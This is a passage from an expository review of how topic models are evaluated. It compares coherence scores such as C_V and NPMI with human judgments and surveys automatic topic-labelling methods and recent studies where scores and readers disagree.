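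With counts from Wikipedia, C_V's correlation with human ratings averaged 0.73 over the six sets, compared with 0.65 for NPMI, 0.60 for UCI and 0.36 for UMass. But on the *New York Times* topics that Aletras and Stevenson had collected, NPMI was marginally better than C_V, at 0.806 against 0.803. C_V averaged 0.81 on the three sets with ten top words per topic and only 0.65 on the three with five, although the sets also differed in their texts and raters.

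The best of 237,912 candidates will score well partly because it happens to suit the test data. Röder and colleagues checked for this by leaving out one set at a time, and C_V or a close variant always had the highest average on the other five. The choice therefore did not depend on a single set, but this check doesn't show how C_V would do on new topics.

### Single topics and whole models

All these correlations compare single topics. Researchers more often use coherence scores to compare whole models, by averaging over each model's topics. Lau and colleagues tested both uses on the topics from the 2009 intrusion study, 876 from Wikipedia and 900 from the *New York Times*. They collected an average of 8.4 ratings per topic. The table gives the Pearson correlations with those ratings, using a reference corpus from the same source as the topics. (The vector method always used Wikipedia.)

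| Score | Wikipedia, single topics | Wikipedia, whole models | *New York Times*, single topics | *New York Times*, whole models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | 0.533 | 0.490 | 0.719 | 0.965 |
| NPMI | 0.638 | 0.903 | 0.741 | 0.979 |
| UMass formula, counted in the reference corpus | 0.579 | 0.959 | 0.471 | 0.887 |
| Vectors, as in Aletras and Stevenson | 0.682 | 0.859 | 0.682 | 0.941 |
| One person against the others | 0.624 | – | 0.634 | – |

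Nearly all the scores look much better when they are used to compare whole models, because averaging over topics partly cancels a score's errors on single topics but keeps the real differences between models. For example, assume that a topic's human rating and its coherence score each equal its true clarity plus an independent error. If clarity has a variance of 1 and each error has a variance of 0.5, the correlation over single topics is 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67.

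Averaging over 100 topics per model shrinks the variance of the average error to 0.5/100 = 0.005. If 5% of the variance in clarity comes from differences between models, the variance of the average clarity shrinks only to 0.05 + 0.95/100 = 0.0595, because those differences do not average out. The correlation then rises to 0.0595 / 0.0645, or about 0.92, although the score is no more accurate for any single topic. If all the models were equally clear, the correlation would stay at 0.67.

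Averaging doesn't remove errors that affect most of a model's topics in the same way. If one model's topics tend to have rarer words than another's, PMI will overrate them as a group. This may be why PMI did no better on whole Wikipedia models than on single topics. These shared errors became a bigger worry with neural topic models, which use neural networks or word embeddings.

The correlations for whole models are also less certain than they look, because each is calculated from only nine models. With nine independent data points, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.59 to 0.98.

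Lau and colleagues automated word intrusion and also found closer agreement with people on whole models than on single topics. They trained a program to pick the planted word from how often the six words occurred together. For whole models, its success rates correlated with people's at 0.95 on Wikipedia and 0.91 on the *New York Times*. For single topics, the correlations were only 0.55 and 0.60, clearly below the roughly 0.75 between two groups of people. A high coherence score is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing between these models, but much weaker evidence that people will recognise a particular topic.

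### Coherent topics on the wrong documents

Coherence scores use only a topic's top words, so they cannot show whether the model assigned the topic to the right documents. In *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017), Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin found that topic coherence and the quality of these assignments can differ widely. They had deliberately built a model whose topics were very coherent but described the documents poorly, and someone choosing a model by coherence alone could have picked it.

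They therefore also automated topic intrusion, with a program that used word co-occurrence and search-engine measures to predict which topic did not belong with a document. *Topic Intrusion for Automatic Topic Model Evaluation* (Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin, 2018) replaced that program with a neural network. The network takes as input a document, a topic's ten top words and a search-engine measure of how relevant the document is to those words, and estimates how likely the topic is to be the intruder.

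Bhatia and colleagues used five models, including the deliberately bad one, and two collections, one of news articles and one of mixed British texts. For each model and collection, people looked for the intruder in 100 documents, and each puzzle had about seven usable answers. The researchers trained the network on one collection and tested it on the other.

Across the five models, the network's average scores had a correlation of 0.92 with people's success rates on the news articles and 0.91 on the British texts, compared with 0.85 on both for the older program. These correlations rest on only five models, even fewer than the earlier nine, and one of the five was built to fail, which probably made the differences easier to predict. On single documents, the network's score differed from the share of people who found the intruder by 0.20 on the news articles and 0.21 on the British texts.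 The older program's errors were about twice as large, partly because it made an all-or-nothing choice, while the network could give scores in between.

Bhatia and colleagues also used the network to rank topics by how much they looked like intruders in the documents where the model had given them the most weight. Among the worst-ranked topics of the correlated topic model was "show, music, film, movie, won, festival, tickets, game, band, play". Most people could easily label this "entertainment". The ranking came from the network and not from people, so it may be wrong about this topic. If it is right, the label fits the words but would mislead anyone who used it to find out what those documents were about.

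## Automatic labelers before large language models, 2007 to 2020

In 2007, Mei and colleagues set four requirements for a good topic label. People should be able to understand it, and it should be relevant to the topic, cover all of the topic and distinguish that topic from the others in the model. In a collection of database papers, for example, the label "database systems" would be easy to understand, but it would be relevant to almost every topic and so wouldn't help anyone tell them apart.

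Mei and colleagues used phrases as labels because they considered single words too general and sentences too specific. They tried two ways of extracting candidate phrases from the text collection. The first used a program to split sentences into grammatical chunks and kept the 1,000 most frequent noun phrases. The second kept the 1,000 word pairs with the strongest statistical evidence that the words belong together. Both methods produced many useless phrases. The most frequent noun phrases in database abstracts included "this paper" and "the problem", and the top word pairs in news articles included "he said" and "last year". Choosing good labels therefore depended mostly on the score that matched candidates with topics.

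### Scoring a phrase against a topic

The simpler of their two scores, called zero-order relevance, adds up how much more probable each word u of a phrase is in the topic θ than in general:

Score(l, θ) = Σ log [p(u | θ) / p(u)]

The label "clustering algorithm" scores well if both of its words are prominent in the topic, but the score doesn't reflect what the phrase means as a whole. Mei and colleagues point out that a computer science topic containing "tree" and "apple" may not be about apple trees.

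Their better score, first-order relevance, looks at the words that occur around a phrase in a collection C. These words give the phrase its own distribution, p(w | l), and the best label is the one whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the topic. Dividing both distributions by p(w | C), the word's overall frequency in the collection, splits the negative divergence into two sums:

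−D(θ‖l) = Σ p(w | θ) log [p(w | l) / p(w | C)] − Σ p(w | θ) log [p(w | θ) / p(w | C)]

The second sum doesn't involve the label, so it is the same for every candidate and can be dropped. In the first, the logarithm measures how much more often a word occurs near the phrase than elsewhere, which is the PMI of the word and the phrase. The score is therefore an expected PMI, weighted by the topic's probabilities:

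Score(l, θ) = Σ p(w | θ) × PMI(w, l)

To try this by hand, suppose a topic about how Apple computers store files has only three words. The table gives invented figures for how often each word occurs near each of two candidate labels, compared with its frequency in the whole collection. The figures leave out the words in the labels themselves.

| Word | Probability in the topic | Near "file system" | Near "apple tree" |
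|---|---|---|---|
| tree | 0.5 | 6 times as often | 3 times as often |
| apple | 0.3 | 4 times as often | 3 times as often |
| disk | 0.2 | 20 times as often | 0.1 times as often |

"File system" scores 0.5 × log 6 + 0.3 × log 4 + 0.2 × log 20 = 1.91. "Apple tree" scores 0.5 × log 3 + 0.3 × log 3 + 0.2 × log 0.1 = 0.42, so "file system" wins. The zero-order score would have chosen "apple tree", because neither "file" nor "system" is in the topic. (If the phrase's own words counted, "apple tree" could win here as well, since it always comes with an "apple" and a "tree".)

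If "disk" never occurred near "apple tree", their PMI would be undefined. Mei and colleagues suggest skipping such words or, preferably, smoothing the counts so that none is zero. Skipping "disk" would make the score for "apple tree" too high, because "disk" is the only word that lowers it.

A single label often covers only part of a topic, so the method can pick several, one at a time. Each new label l should have a high score but differ from the labels l′ already chosen:

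λ × Score(l, θ) − (1 − λ) × max Sim(l′, l)

Sim is the negative KL divergence between two labels' distributions. Mei and colleagues set λ to 0.2, which puts most of the weight on avoiding repetition. If a topic already has the label "clustering algorithm", the method should then rank "dimension reduction" above "clustering technique".

The method favors labels that are specific to a topic by subtracting μ times a label's average score on the other topics. Suppose that "data management" scores 1.6 on the clustering topic and averages 1.4 on the others, while "clustering algorithm" scores 1.5 on the clustering topic and averages 0.2 on the others. With μ = 1, "data management" ends up with 0.2 and "clustering algorithm" with 1.3.

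### What the assessors preferred

Mei and colleagues tested the method on 1,848 abstracts from a database conference and 2,246 news articles. Three assessors ranked the labels for 12 topics from the abstracts and 18 from the news. They also saw each topic's word distribution and its most relevant documents. When they compared three methods, they gave two points to the best, one to the second and none to the worst.

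| Collection | Labels per topic | Top words | Zero-order | First-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database abstracts | 1 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.49 |
| Database abstracts | 5 | 0.36 | 1.15 | 1.51 |
| News | 1 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| News | 5 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.48 |

The first-order score did clearly best in three of the four comparisons, but with one label per news topic it was hardly better than the topic's most probable word. Mei and colleagues explain that scientists use many informative phrases, such as "mining association rules", while common phrases in the news tend to be general, such as "united states".

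The assessors still preferred labels written by a person. With one label per topic, the human-written label received 65% of the points for database topics and 76% for news topics. For a topic with the words "air", "plane", "flight", "pilot" and "crew", the program chose "air force" and the person wrote "air plane crash".

A later test was much less favourable to the 2007 method. *One Rating to Rule Them All?* (Hosseiny Marani, Levine and Baumer, 2022) had 299 people read excerpts from a topic's documents and then rate its labels from 1 to 100. Labels from a modified version of the method scored about 21 points lower than the plain top words. Two of the three collections were blogs by parents of autistic children and the diaries of a 19th-century writer. These probably contain fewer fixed technical phrases than database abstracts, so the method may not suit them.

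The label also depends on which collection the program takes its phrases from. One database topic was about index structures, which help a computer find records on a disk, and had the top words "tree", "trees" and "spatial". Its labels included "r tree" and "index structures" when the phrases came from database papers, and "decision trees", a method for making predictions, when they came from data mining papers. Mei and colleagues present this as a way to see a topic from another field's point of view. But "decision trees" is the wrong label for someone who wants to know what the original papers are about, and the program doesn't warn them of this.

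### One word as the label

A simpler approach is to use one of the topic's own words as its label. In *Best Topic Word Selection for Topic Labelling* (Lau, Newman and colleagues, 2010), people chose the best word for topics such as "trout, fish, fly, fishing, water, angler, stream, rod, flies, salmon". "Fishing" is an excellent label for that topic. The study used only the topics that people had rated most coherent, 40 from news articles and 40 from books.

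Even so, people agreed on the best word only about half the time for the news topics. One clear topic contained both "health" and "medical", and either would do. People also apparently chose a topic's most probable word partly because it was at the top of the list. Lau and colleagues divided the number of votes for that word by the number for the topic's most popular word. On news topics, this ratio averaged 0.35 when the most probable word came first and 0.23 when other people saw the words in random order.

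Some clear topics contain no word that names them. For "window, nave, aisle, transept, chapel, tower, arch, pointed, arches, roof", six people chose "chapel", two chose "arch", and four others each chose a different word. Lau and colleagues suggested "church architecture" instead, which a program restricted to the top words could not produce.

### Titles from Wikipedia

The next method drew its labels from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most coherent topics have an article there. In *Automatic Labelling of Topic Models*, Lau, Grieser and colleagues (2011) sent each topic's top ten words to two search engines and took the titles of the best-matching articles as candidates. They then added any shorter article titles contained in these. "United States Constitution", for example, yields "United States" and "Constitution", but not "States Constitution", which has no article. They removed shorter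 titles whose articles had little to do with the original candidates, judging by Wikipedia's links and categories. Finally, they added the topic's top five words, in case the searches failed. This gave about 27 candidates per topic.

To choose among the candidate labels, the program computed ten features for each. Seven, including PMI and the χ² test, measured how strongly the candidate and the top words are associated in Wikipedia. The others were the candidate's length in words, the share of its words that are also top words, and a search engine score. A support vector model trained on human ratings combined the features into a ranking.

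At least ten people rated each candidate label from 0 to 3. A 3 meant "a perfect description of the topic", a 2 meant a reasonable label that didn't completely capture the topic, a 1 meant a label that was related to the topic but not a good one, and a 0 meant a completely inappropriate label. Lau and colleagues included fake labels such as "been" to catch careless raters.

The program started with 100 topics from each of four collections. The table shows how many topics remained after a filter, and the average ratings of three labels per topic: the one the program ranked first, the one χ² alone ranked first, and the best available candidate.

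| Collection | Topics kept | χ² alone | Trained ranker | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 45 | 1.84 | 1.98 | 2.45 |
| Books | 38 | 1.75 | 1.91 | 2.29 |
| News | 60 | 1.96 | 2.02 | 2.45 |
| Biomedical abstracts | 85 | 1.73 | 1.79 | 2.31 |

The typical label was reasonable but incomplete. The ranker worked nearly as well when it was trained on one collection and used to label another, with average ratings from 1.77 to 2.03, so a user would not need new ratings for every collection. Its labels scored at most 0.16 higher than those chosen by χ² alone, and the best candidates scored another 0.4 to 0.5 higher. The true gap between the ranker's labels and the best candidates is probably a little smaller, because the highest of 27 average ratings is partly due to luck.

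The Wikipedia titles were better candidate labels than phrases from the collection. When Lau and colleagues ran the 2007 method on three of the collections, its first choices averaged between 1.26 and 1.53, and even the best of its five labels per topic averaged below 2. They also asked people to write the labels they considered ideal. About 60% of these exactly matched Wikipedia titles, and 36% occurred in the collection.

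### The 172 topics that nobody labeled

These ratings cover 228 of 400 topics. Before labeling, Lau and colleagues removed every topic with an average PMI below 0.4 and every topic in which fewer than five of the top ten words were usually nouns. They removed 43% of all topics and 62% of those from books. They found that the discarded topics were mostly "junk" or mixed topics that were hard to label.

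This is defensible because a topic such as "oct, sept, nov, aug, dec, july, sun, lite, adv, globe", which mixes months with newspaper names, has no good label, and failing to find one is hardly a flaw in the program. People who want labels for browsing a collection can also hide such topics.

But the ratings then cover only topics that already look easy to label. The average over the 228 topics is about 1.9. If labels for the other 172 had averaged 1, which seems plausible for junk and mixed topics, the average over all 400 would be about 1.5. The filter may also have favoured this labeler. It kept topics whose words often occur together in Wikipedia, and the program also used Wikipedia to find and rank its labels.

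The raters saw each topic's top ten words but no documents, so their ratings, like coherence scores, can't show whether a label suits the documents the model assigned to the topic.

Smith, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Representations for Topic Understanding*, tested a similar labeler without either restriction. They kept all 50 topics of a model of *New York Times* articles. People judged the labels against the titles of each topic's ten leading documents, and could also read the beginning of the text. Each judge saw up to five labels, four written by other people and one automatic, and picked the best and the worst. The automatic labels clearly received the fewest votes for best and the most for worst.

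The automatic labels did better on coherent topics. The labels "music" and "food", for two of the most coherent topics, received the most votes for best and none for worst. Automatic labels received 61 votes for best across the 13 most coherent topics, compared with 45 across the 13 least coherent. Smith and colleagues left out the 2011 method's trained ranker and shorter titles, so the full method might have done better. But the difference between coherent and incoherent topics is what one would expect if removing the incoherent ones had raised the 2011 ratings.

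Later researchers reused the 228 topics without going back to the other 172. *Labelling Topics using Unsupervised Graph-based Methods* (Aletras and Stevenson, 2014) ranked the same candidate labels without training on any ratings. Its program searched the web for a topic's top words and linked words that appeared close together in the titles of the results. It then scored each word with PageRank, an algorithm that counts a word as important if other important words link to it. A label's score was the sum of its words' scores. The program's first-choice labels had average ratings between 1.90 and 2.08, slightly better than the trained ranker's on every collection. Mekaoui, Sofyan and colleagues were still using this set of topics to test a new labeler in 2025, in *Efficient Topic Extraction via Graph-Based Labeling*.

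### Labels from embeddings

*Embeddings* represent words or documents as vectors, with similar ones pointing in similar directions. Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2016), in *Automatic Labelling of Topics with Neural Embeddings*, used them in place of the search engines. They gave every Wikipedia title of up to four words two vectors, one based on its article's text and one on the words around the title wherever it appears in Wikipedia. The program averages the title's cosine similarity to the topic's ten top words for each kind of vector, then adds the two averages to measure the title's relevance to the topic.

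The two kinds of vector tend to produce different labels. For a topic about business computing, the first produced specific titles such as "microsoft exchange server" and "windows server 2008", while the second produced general ones such as "software" and "operating system".

A ranker then reordered the 19 best candidates using four features: the title's length in words, its overlap with the top words, its article's importance according to PageRank, and its similarity in spelling to the top words. The spelling feature compares three-letter sequences, so "virtualization" and "virtual" count as similar.

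New raters scored the candidates on the same 0-to-3 scale. When the ranker was trained on the other three collections, its first choices averaged between 1.92 and 2.03. The best candidates averaged between 2.48 and 2.56. Scores for the first choices rose most on the biomedical topics, from about 1.8 to 2.01. Lau and colleagues had suspected in 2011 that Wikipedia suited these topics less well and that lay raters might struggle with them, but neither problem seems to have been serious.

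Ranking by spelling alone gave averages between 1.91 and 2.04, so the trained ranker added almost nothing. This may be partly because raters who see only a list of words can easily approve of a label that repeats them. For "rate, population, prevalence, study, incidence, datum, increase, mortality, age, death", the program chose "mortality rate", which repeats two of the words, but "epidemiology" would cover the topic better.

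The 2007 method compared a label with the model's other topics, but neither this ranker nor the one from 2011 does. The raters also judged each topic separately, so two topics could share a label and both get top marks. Neither the method nor the test still checked for discrimination, the fourth of the original demands. The field's persistent problems, according to Mekaoui and colleagues, include labels that are too generic or don't discriminate enough.

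### Labels that a network writes

All these methods choose from a fixed list, so they fail if the list has no suitable label. In *Automatic Generation of Topic Labels* (2020), Alokaili, Aletras and Stevenson instead trained a neural network to generate labels. One part of the network turns the topic's words into vectors. The other produces the label word by word, choosing the most probable next word given the topic and the label so far.

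Such a network needs far more training examples than the 228 rated topics, so Alokaili and colleagues made about 226,000 artificial ones from Wikipedia. Each example treated 30 words from an article as the topic and the article's title as its label. One version used the article's first 30 words, and another used the 30 words most characteristic of it.

They tested the network on topics from the 2016 study, counting labels with an average rating of at least 2 as correct answers. They excluded nine topics that had no such label, leaving 219. They scored each generated label against the closest correct answer using BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their embeddings, so a correct label in different words can still score well.

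The best version scored 0.929, compared with 0.902 for using the top two words as the label. The difference is statistically significant, but it is hard to say how much it would matter to a reader, because Alokaili and colleagues did not have people rate the new labels. Some of their examples are good, such as "united states presidential election" for a topic about voting. Others are poor, such as "the vanishing of flight" for a topic about air travel and "fight lewis and hoya" for one about boxing.

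### Topics without a good name

These labelers give every topic a label. The methods that rank candidates return the highest-scoring one, however low its score, and the network keeps producing words until it has a label. The network labeled an incoherent topic beginning with "mr, mrs, young, lady, look" as "the". It labeled a clear topic about arteries and stents as "and", which Alokaili and colleagues attribute to the lack of specialised medical text in the training data.

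These failures are at least obvious, but labels taken from Wikipedia titles can look convincing when they are wrong, because every title names something. In the study by Smith and colleagues, an incoherent topic with the words "years", "home" and "work" became "refusal of work". Another, with "death", "family" and "board", became "death of michael jackson". The articles could not have been about his death, because they were from January 2007 and he died in June 2009.

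A topic can also be clear but too new for the labeler's list of names. In *A Novel Fast Framework for Topic Labeling Based on Similarity-preserved Hashing* (2016), Mao, Hao and colleagues noted this problem for topics that emerge on Twitter before they have a Wikipedia article. Their program compares a new topic with a regularly updated database of labeled topics and gives it the labels of the most similar ones. This helps if someone has already tagged the new subject elsewhere, but otherwise the topic gets the name of a similar older subject.

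Smith and colleagues suggest using automatic labels only for the more coherent topics and having people label or improve the rest. That would probably have prevented the label "refusal of work", since its topic was among the least coherent in the model, but not the label "and", where the labeler failed on a coherent topic about arteries.

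## Where coherence scores and human readers disagree, 2021 to 2026

Smith and colleagues advised using automatic labels only for coherent topics, which requires a reliable way to tell which topics are coherent. By 2020, most researchers used NPMI for this. But the studies that had compared NPMI with human judgments used LDA and similar models. Many newer topic models were neural, and their topics often look quite different. When fitted to Wikipedia, LDA might produce "station, line, bridge, railway, trains", and a neural model might produce "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae".

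In 2021, Hoyle and colleagues reviewed forty papers on neural topic models. All forty claimed that their models produced more coherent topics than earlier ones, but none had tested this systematically with people. Many of the scores were also hard to reproduce. About three quarters of the papers did not name their reference corpus. Several counted two words as occurring together if they appeared anywhere in the same document, although nobody had compared this version of NPMI with human judgments.

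NPMI scores were also open to doubt on theoretical grounds, because some word embeddings amount to compressed tables of PMI values. A model that builds topics from these embeddings could score well on NPMI without describing the collection well.

### A clear winner on NPMI only

Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with D-VAE, a neural variant of LDA, and the embedded topic model (ETM), a neural model that builds its topics from word embeddings. They fitted all three to 28,500 Wikipedia articles and 273,000 *New York Times* articles. For each model, they tried 164 combinations of settings and kept the 50-topic version with the highest NPMI. People then either looked for intruding words or rated, from 1 to 3, how related a topic's top ten words were.

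To decide how many people they needed, they simulated two models, one with four fewer coherent topics out of fifty. A study would need about 15 people per topic for a 90% chance of detecting this difference with ratings, and about 25 with word intrusion. A study with eight people per topic, as in 2009, could easily miss it.

D-VAE had clearly the highest NPMI on both collections, and LDA was clearly second. The human evaluations did not confirm this order. D-VAE did better on word intrusion, but LDA did better on the ratings. All the averages were close, at 0.7 to 0.8 for intrusion and 2.5 to 2.8 for ratings.

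For single topics, NPMI's rank correlation with human judgments ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the collection, the test and the reference corpus. In 2013, Aletras and Stevenson found about 0.75 for LDA topics. Part of the drop may be because Hoyle and colleagues kept only the best-scoring version of each model. That probably left few really bad topics, which are the easiest to identify with a score.

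They also estimated how often coherence scores would mislead a researcher. They drew two random sets of 50 topics from the 150 topics for a collection, treated them as the output of two models, and tested whether the sets differed significantly in coherence and in human judgments. They repeated this a thousand times. In the best case, with C_V, 19% of the significant differences in coherence came without a meaningful difference in human judgments. For NPMI, the figure was between 31% and 48%.

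These rates depend on how often the two sets really differ. Both sets came from the same pool, so large real differences were probably rare, and the error rate should be lower for models that are far apart. But people judged the three models in this study to be fairly close, and researchers mostly use coherence scores to show small improvements over a recent competing model.

### Good scores for topics that people found unclear

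Some of the largest disagreements concern single topics. The table shows six of them, with the first few of their top words.

| Top words | Model | NPMI | Average rating | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | D-VAE | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| waterline, conning, turrets, boilers, amidships | D-VAE | 0.33 | 1.93 | 65% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | LDA | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
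| condolences, mourns, mourn, board of directors, heartfelt | D-VAE | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | D-VAE | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, New York, New York City | LDA | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The "bedroom" topic comes from the newspaper's real-estate listings and the "condolences" topic from its obituaries. Both make sense to someone who knows the newspaper, but only 23% of people found the intruder, hardly more than the 17% expected from guessing. People still rated the obituary topic fairly high. They presumably saw what most of the words had in common, then picked "board of directors" as the intruder when it was on the list, much as people had picked "taxis" in 2009.

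Almost anyone can see that the last two topics are about health insurance and city government, but their NPMI is low. Hoyle and colleagues suggest that the words in such topics, although related, may not often appear within ten words of each other.

The "inc" topic consists of abbreviations from company earnings reports, and the "waterline" topic consists of words for parts of warships. People who don't know these words can't tell whether they belong together. Hoyle and colleagues asked participants whether they knew the words they were judging. Participants said they did more than 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE, the model with the best NPMI. Fewer participants tended to know the words in topics with higher coherence scores, with a correlation of −0.29.

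This follows from the formula. NPMI is highest for words that almost never appear apart, and specialist terms fit that description more often than common words do. "Basidia" (the cells on which many fungi form their spores) rarely appears in an article that doesn't mention spores, while "city" appears in articles about nearly everything.

### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Neither ratings nor intrusion tests cover what most users do with a topic, which is to write a label and apply it to documents. Doogan and Buntine (2021) therefore had experts do this in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*. The researchers fitted LDA and MetaLDA, a model for short texts that also uses word embeddings, to four versions of a set of about 124,000 tweets with #Auspol, a hashtag for discussing Australian politics.

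Four researchers with different political views tried to label 780 topics from three of these versions using each topic's top ten words, and wrote "NA" if they could not. For 120 of the topics, two experts also read the 30 most representative tweets and agreed on a label for each set. Doogan and Buntine could then separately measure four things that researchers may mean when they call a topic interpretable.

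| Meaning | Measure | Relation to coherence scores |
|---|---|---|
| People can label the top words | How many of the four experts wrote a label | No significant correlation |
| People agree on the label | How often the experts' labels matched | No significant correlation |
| People can label the documents | How easy two experts found it after reading the tweets | Only one notable correlation, which was negative |
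| The top words describe the documents | How well the label for the words matched the label for the tweets | None for MetaLDA; one strong correlation for LDA |

The two exceptions in the table come from small subsets, one of about nine topics and the other of about fifteen. Doogan and Buntine tested seven coherence scores on two models and several such subsets, so a few large correlations could easily have appeared by chance.

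The LDA topic "red, wear, flag, blue, gold, black, tape, tie, green, iron" ranked ninth of 60 by NPMI, but the experts could not label it. Most of its words are colours or things that can have a colour, so they give little indication of what people were tweeting about. The experts labelled another topic "Gun control" from the words "law, bill, power, gun, democracy, control, freedom, rule, protect, legislation", but its tweets were about the Foreign Interference Act.

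The scores also gave conflicting results. On one version of the tweets, average C_V was highest with 50 topics for LDA and with 200 for MetaLDA. NPMI was highest with 60 topics when calculated from Wikipedia, and with 10 when calculated from Australian news articles. MetaLDA scored higher than LDA on NPMI when Doogan and Buntine averaged only the best half of its topics, but lower when they averaged all of them. A researcher could therefore justify quite different models by changing the score or how it was averaged.

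These results come from one hashtag and a few experts, and tweets are a difficult case. *TopiCLEAR* (2025), which proposes a method for short texts, notes that words in such texts rarely occur together, so scores based on co-occurrence may fail. That can't fully explain these results, because Doogan and Buntine also counted co-occurrences in longer texts, including Wikipedia and 760,000 news articles. A better explanation may be that slang and political references are common in tweets but rare elsewhere.

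### Different topics from the same texts

Coherence scores also don't measure whether a model would find the same topics again. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, argued that this matters because of how people use topic models. They randomly sampled 50 studies from outside computer science that had applied a topic model to text. In 94% of them, the researchers used the topics as categories for people to read, and in about two thirds of those, they also labeled the topics. Long-established standards for sorting texts into categories by hand require that the same person get the same categories when repeating the work, and that other people sort the texts in much the same way.

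To test whether models met the first standard, Hoyle and colleagues ran LDA and four neural models ten times each, with different settings, on Wikipedia articles and on summaries of bills from the US Congress. They paired each topic with its closest match in every other run and measured the distance between their ranked word lists, giving the top words the most weight. A distance of 0 means the lists are identical, and 1 means they share no words. With 50 topics from Wikipedia and the larger of two vocabularies, the average distance was 0.32 for LDA and between 0.43 and 0.63 for the neural models. LDA's word lists were the most stable in all sixteen combinations of collection, vocabulary and number of topics.

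For example, LDA's hurricane topic shared nine of its top ten words with the comparison run even in the run least similar to it. D-VAE's version included "tropical", "storm" and "hurricane" in one run, but "southwestward", "dissipation" and "intensifying" in another. Both lists are about the weather, but a person labeling them would probably give them different names.

For the second standard, they compared the models' topics with categories that people had already given the documents, 279 for Wikipedia and 114 for the bills. They assigned each document to its most prominent topic, then counted how often the topics and the human categories matched in grouping a pair of documents together or apart. The adjusted Rand index converts this count to a score, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. With 50 topics, LDA scored 0.34 on the bills, compared with 0.16 to 0.26 for the neural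 models. On Wikipedia its lead was slight, at 0.32 against 0.26 to 0.31, and with 200 topics one neural model scored slightly higher than LDA on each collection.

Much of the neural models' instability came from their settings. When Hoyle and colleagues fixed good settings in advance, the neural models improved, though LDA still did better in most comparisons. Grouping similar topics from all ten runs and averaging them also helped. The combined model matched the human categories better than the median single run in 97% of cases, and better than the worst run in every case.

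If a topic is unstable, its name may not fit any topic in the model's next run. A stable topic can still be useless, like the junk topics of 2010. Hoyle and colleagues checked 35 papers on neural topic models, and none had compared models on stability.

### Philosophy of science and the word-mixing test

Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, repeated the comparison on specialist texts. They fitted six kinds of topic model, each at about 10, 25 and 50 topics, to 16,917 articles from eight philosophy of science journals. Ten philosophy students with training in the field judged the topics, five for each of two tests.

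Two of the models, Top2Vec and BERTopic, group documents with similar embeddings but choose each topic's top words differently. Top2Vec places words and documents in the same space and takes the words closest to the centre of each group. BERTopic takes words that are unusually frequent in a group compared with the others.

Top2Vec had the highest C_V at every size, from 0.72 to 0.80, but the lowest word-intrusion accuracy, 0.693. BERTopic had the second-lowest C_V, from 0.52 to 0.62, and the highest accuracy, 0.900. Across all six kinds of model, the rank correlation between C_V and intrusion accuracy is −0.6. Six models are too few to conclude that higher C_V goes with worse topics, but these results don't support choosing a model by C_V.

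A model can also produce clear topics that nearly repeat each other. Researchers usually check for this with *topic diversity*, the number of different top words divided by the total number of top words. If ten topics have ten top words each, but only 80 different words appear across the lists, their diversity is 0.80. But this measure counts two topics as distinct if they cover the same subject in different words.

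Prouteau and colleagues therefore designed a test called *topic word mixing*. People see eight words and decide whether they come from one topic or two. In half of the puzzles, the words are the top eight of a single topic. In the other half, they are the top four from each of two topics, chosen from the most similar pairs in the model. An invented example is "quantum, particle, measurement, state, spacetime, relativity, geometry, metric". Someone might see two topics, quantum mechanics and relativity, or just one, physics.

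The words are in random order, with four in bold. In a mixed puzzle, the bold words are the ones from one of the topics; in any other puzzle, they are chosen at random. People therefore only have to judge whether the division they see makes sense, not find one themselves.

Top2Vec did best on the word-mixing test, scoring 0.800 on a scale that combines both kinds of errors, which is consistent with its nearly perfect diversity of 0.98 to 1.00. The other models differed less than their diversity suggested. The students also agreed with each other much less than in the intrusion test. Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.27 for word mixing and 0.69 for intrusion.

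Prouteau and colleagues acknowledge that the mixing test partly measures coherence as well as distinctness, because people may reasonably split a single topic in two if its words have little in common. This makes Top2Vec's results harder to explain, since it did best on mixing and worst on intrusion.

Some models had easier intruders than others, but adjusting for this did not change their order in the intrusion results. Prouteau and colleagues had matched the intruders to the top words in frequency but not in meaning, and afterwards measured how similar each intruder's embedding was to those of the top words. People did worse with more similar intruders, but the correlation was only −0.145, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between puzzles. Top2Vec did worst even though both it and BERTopic had relatively easy intruders. Adjusting for similarity lowered BERTopic's accuracy by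 1.35 percentage points.

### Why they disagree

One explanation is that researchers optimised their models for the score. In 2021, Hoyle and colleagues used NPMI to choose the settings of all three models, and the researchers whose publications they reviewed competed largely on such scores. A measure tends to become less informative when people select for it. The clearest direct evidence comes from 2011, when Mimno and colleagues built a model to raise the UMass score. The model's scores rose, but the share of bad topics barely fell.

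Using embeddings doesn't by itself inflate coherence scores. ETM and BERTopic both use them, yet ETM had the lowest NPMI of the three models in 2021 and BERTopic had a low C_V. Inflation is more plausible for Top2Vec, which learned its embedding from the same philosophy articles that Prouteau and colleagues used to count co-occurrences for C_V. Words that are close together in that embedding would therefore tend to score well.

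Unfamiliar words also explain part of the disagreement. People who didn't know the words gave the "spore, basidia" topic an average rating of 2.1, compared with 2.6 from those who did. When Hoyle and colleagues left out answers from people who didn't know a topic's words, D-VAE's results improved substantially. The correlation between ratings and NPMI calculated from Wikipedia rose from 0.48 to 0.59 for the newspaper topics and from 0.41 to 0.51 for the Wikipedia topics. But even with the best coherence measure, about one in six significant differences in coherence was still false.

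Coherence scores did no better when Doogan and Buntine used experts and Prouteau and colleagues used philosophy students. The disagreement therefore doesn't seem to arise simply because other studies asked people who, unlike most users of a topic model, didn't know the texts. The choice of readers still matters, because different readers can reach different conclusions from the same words.

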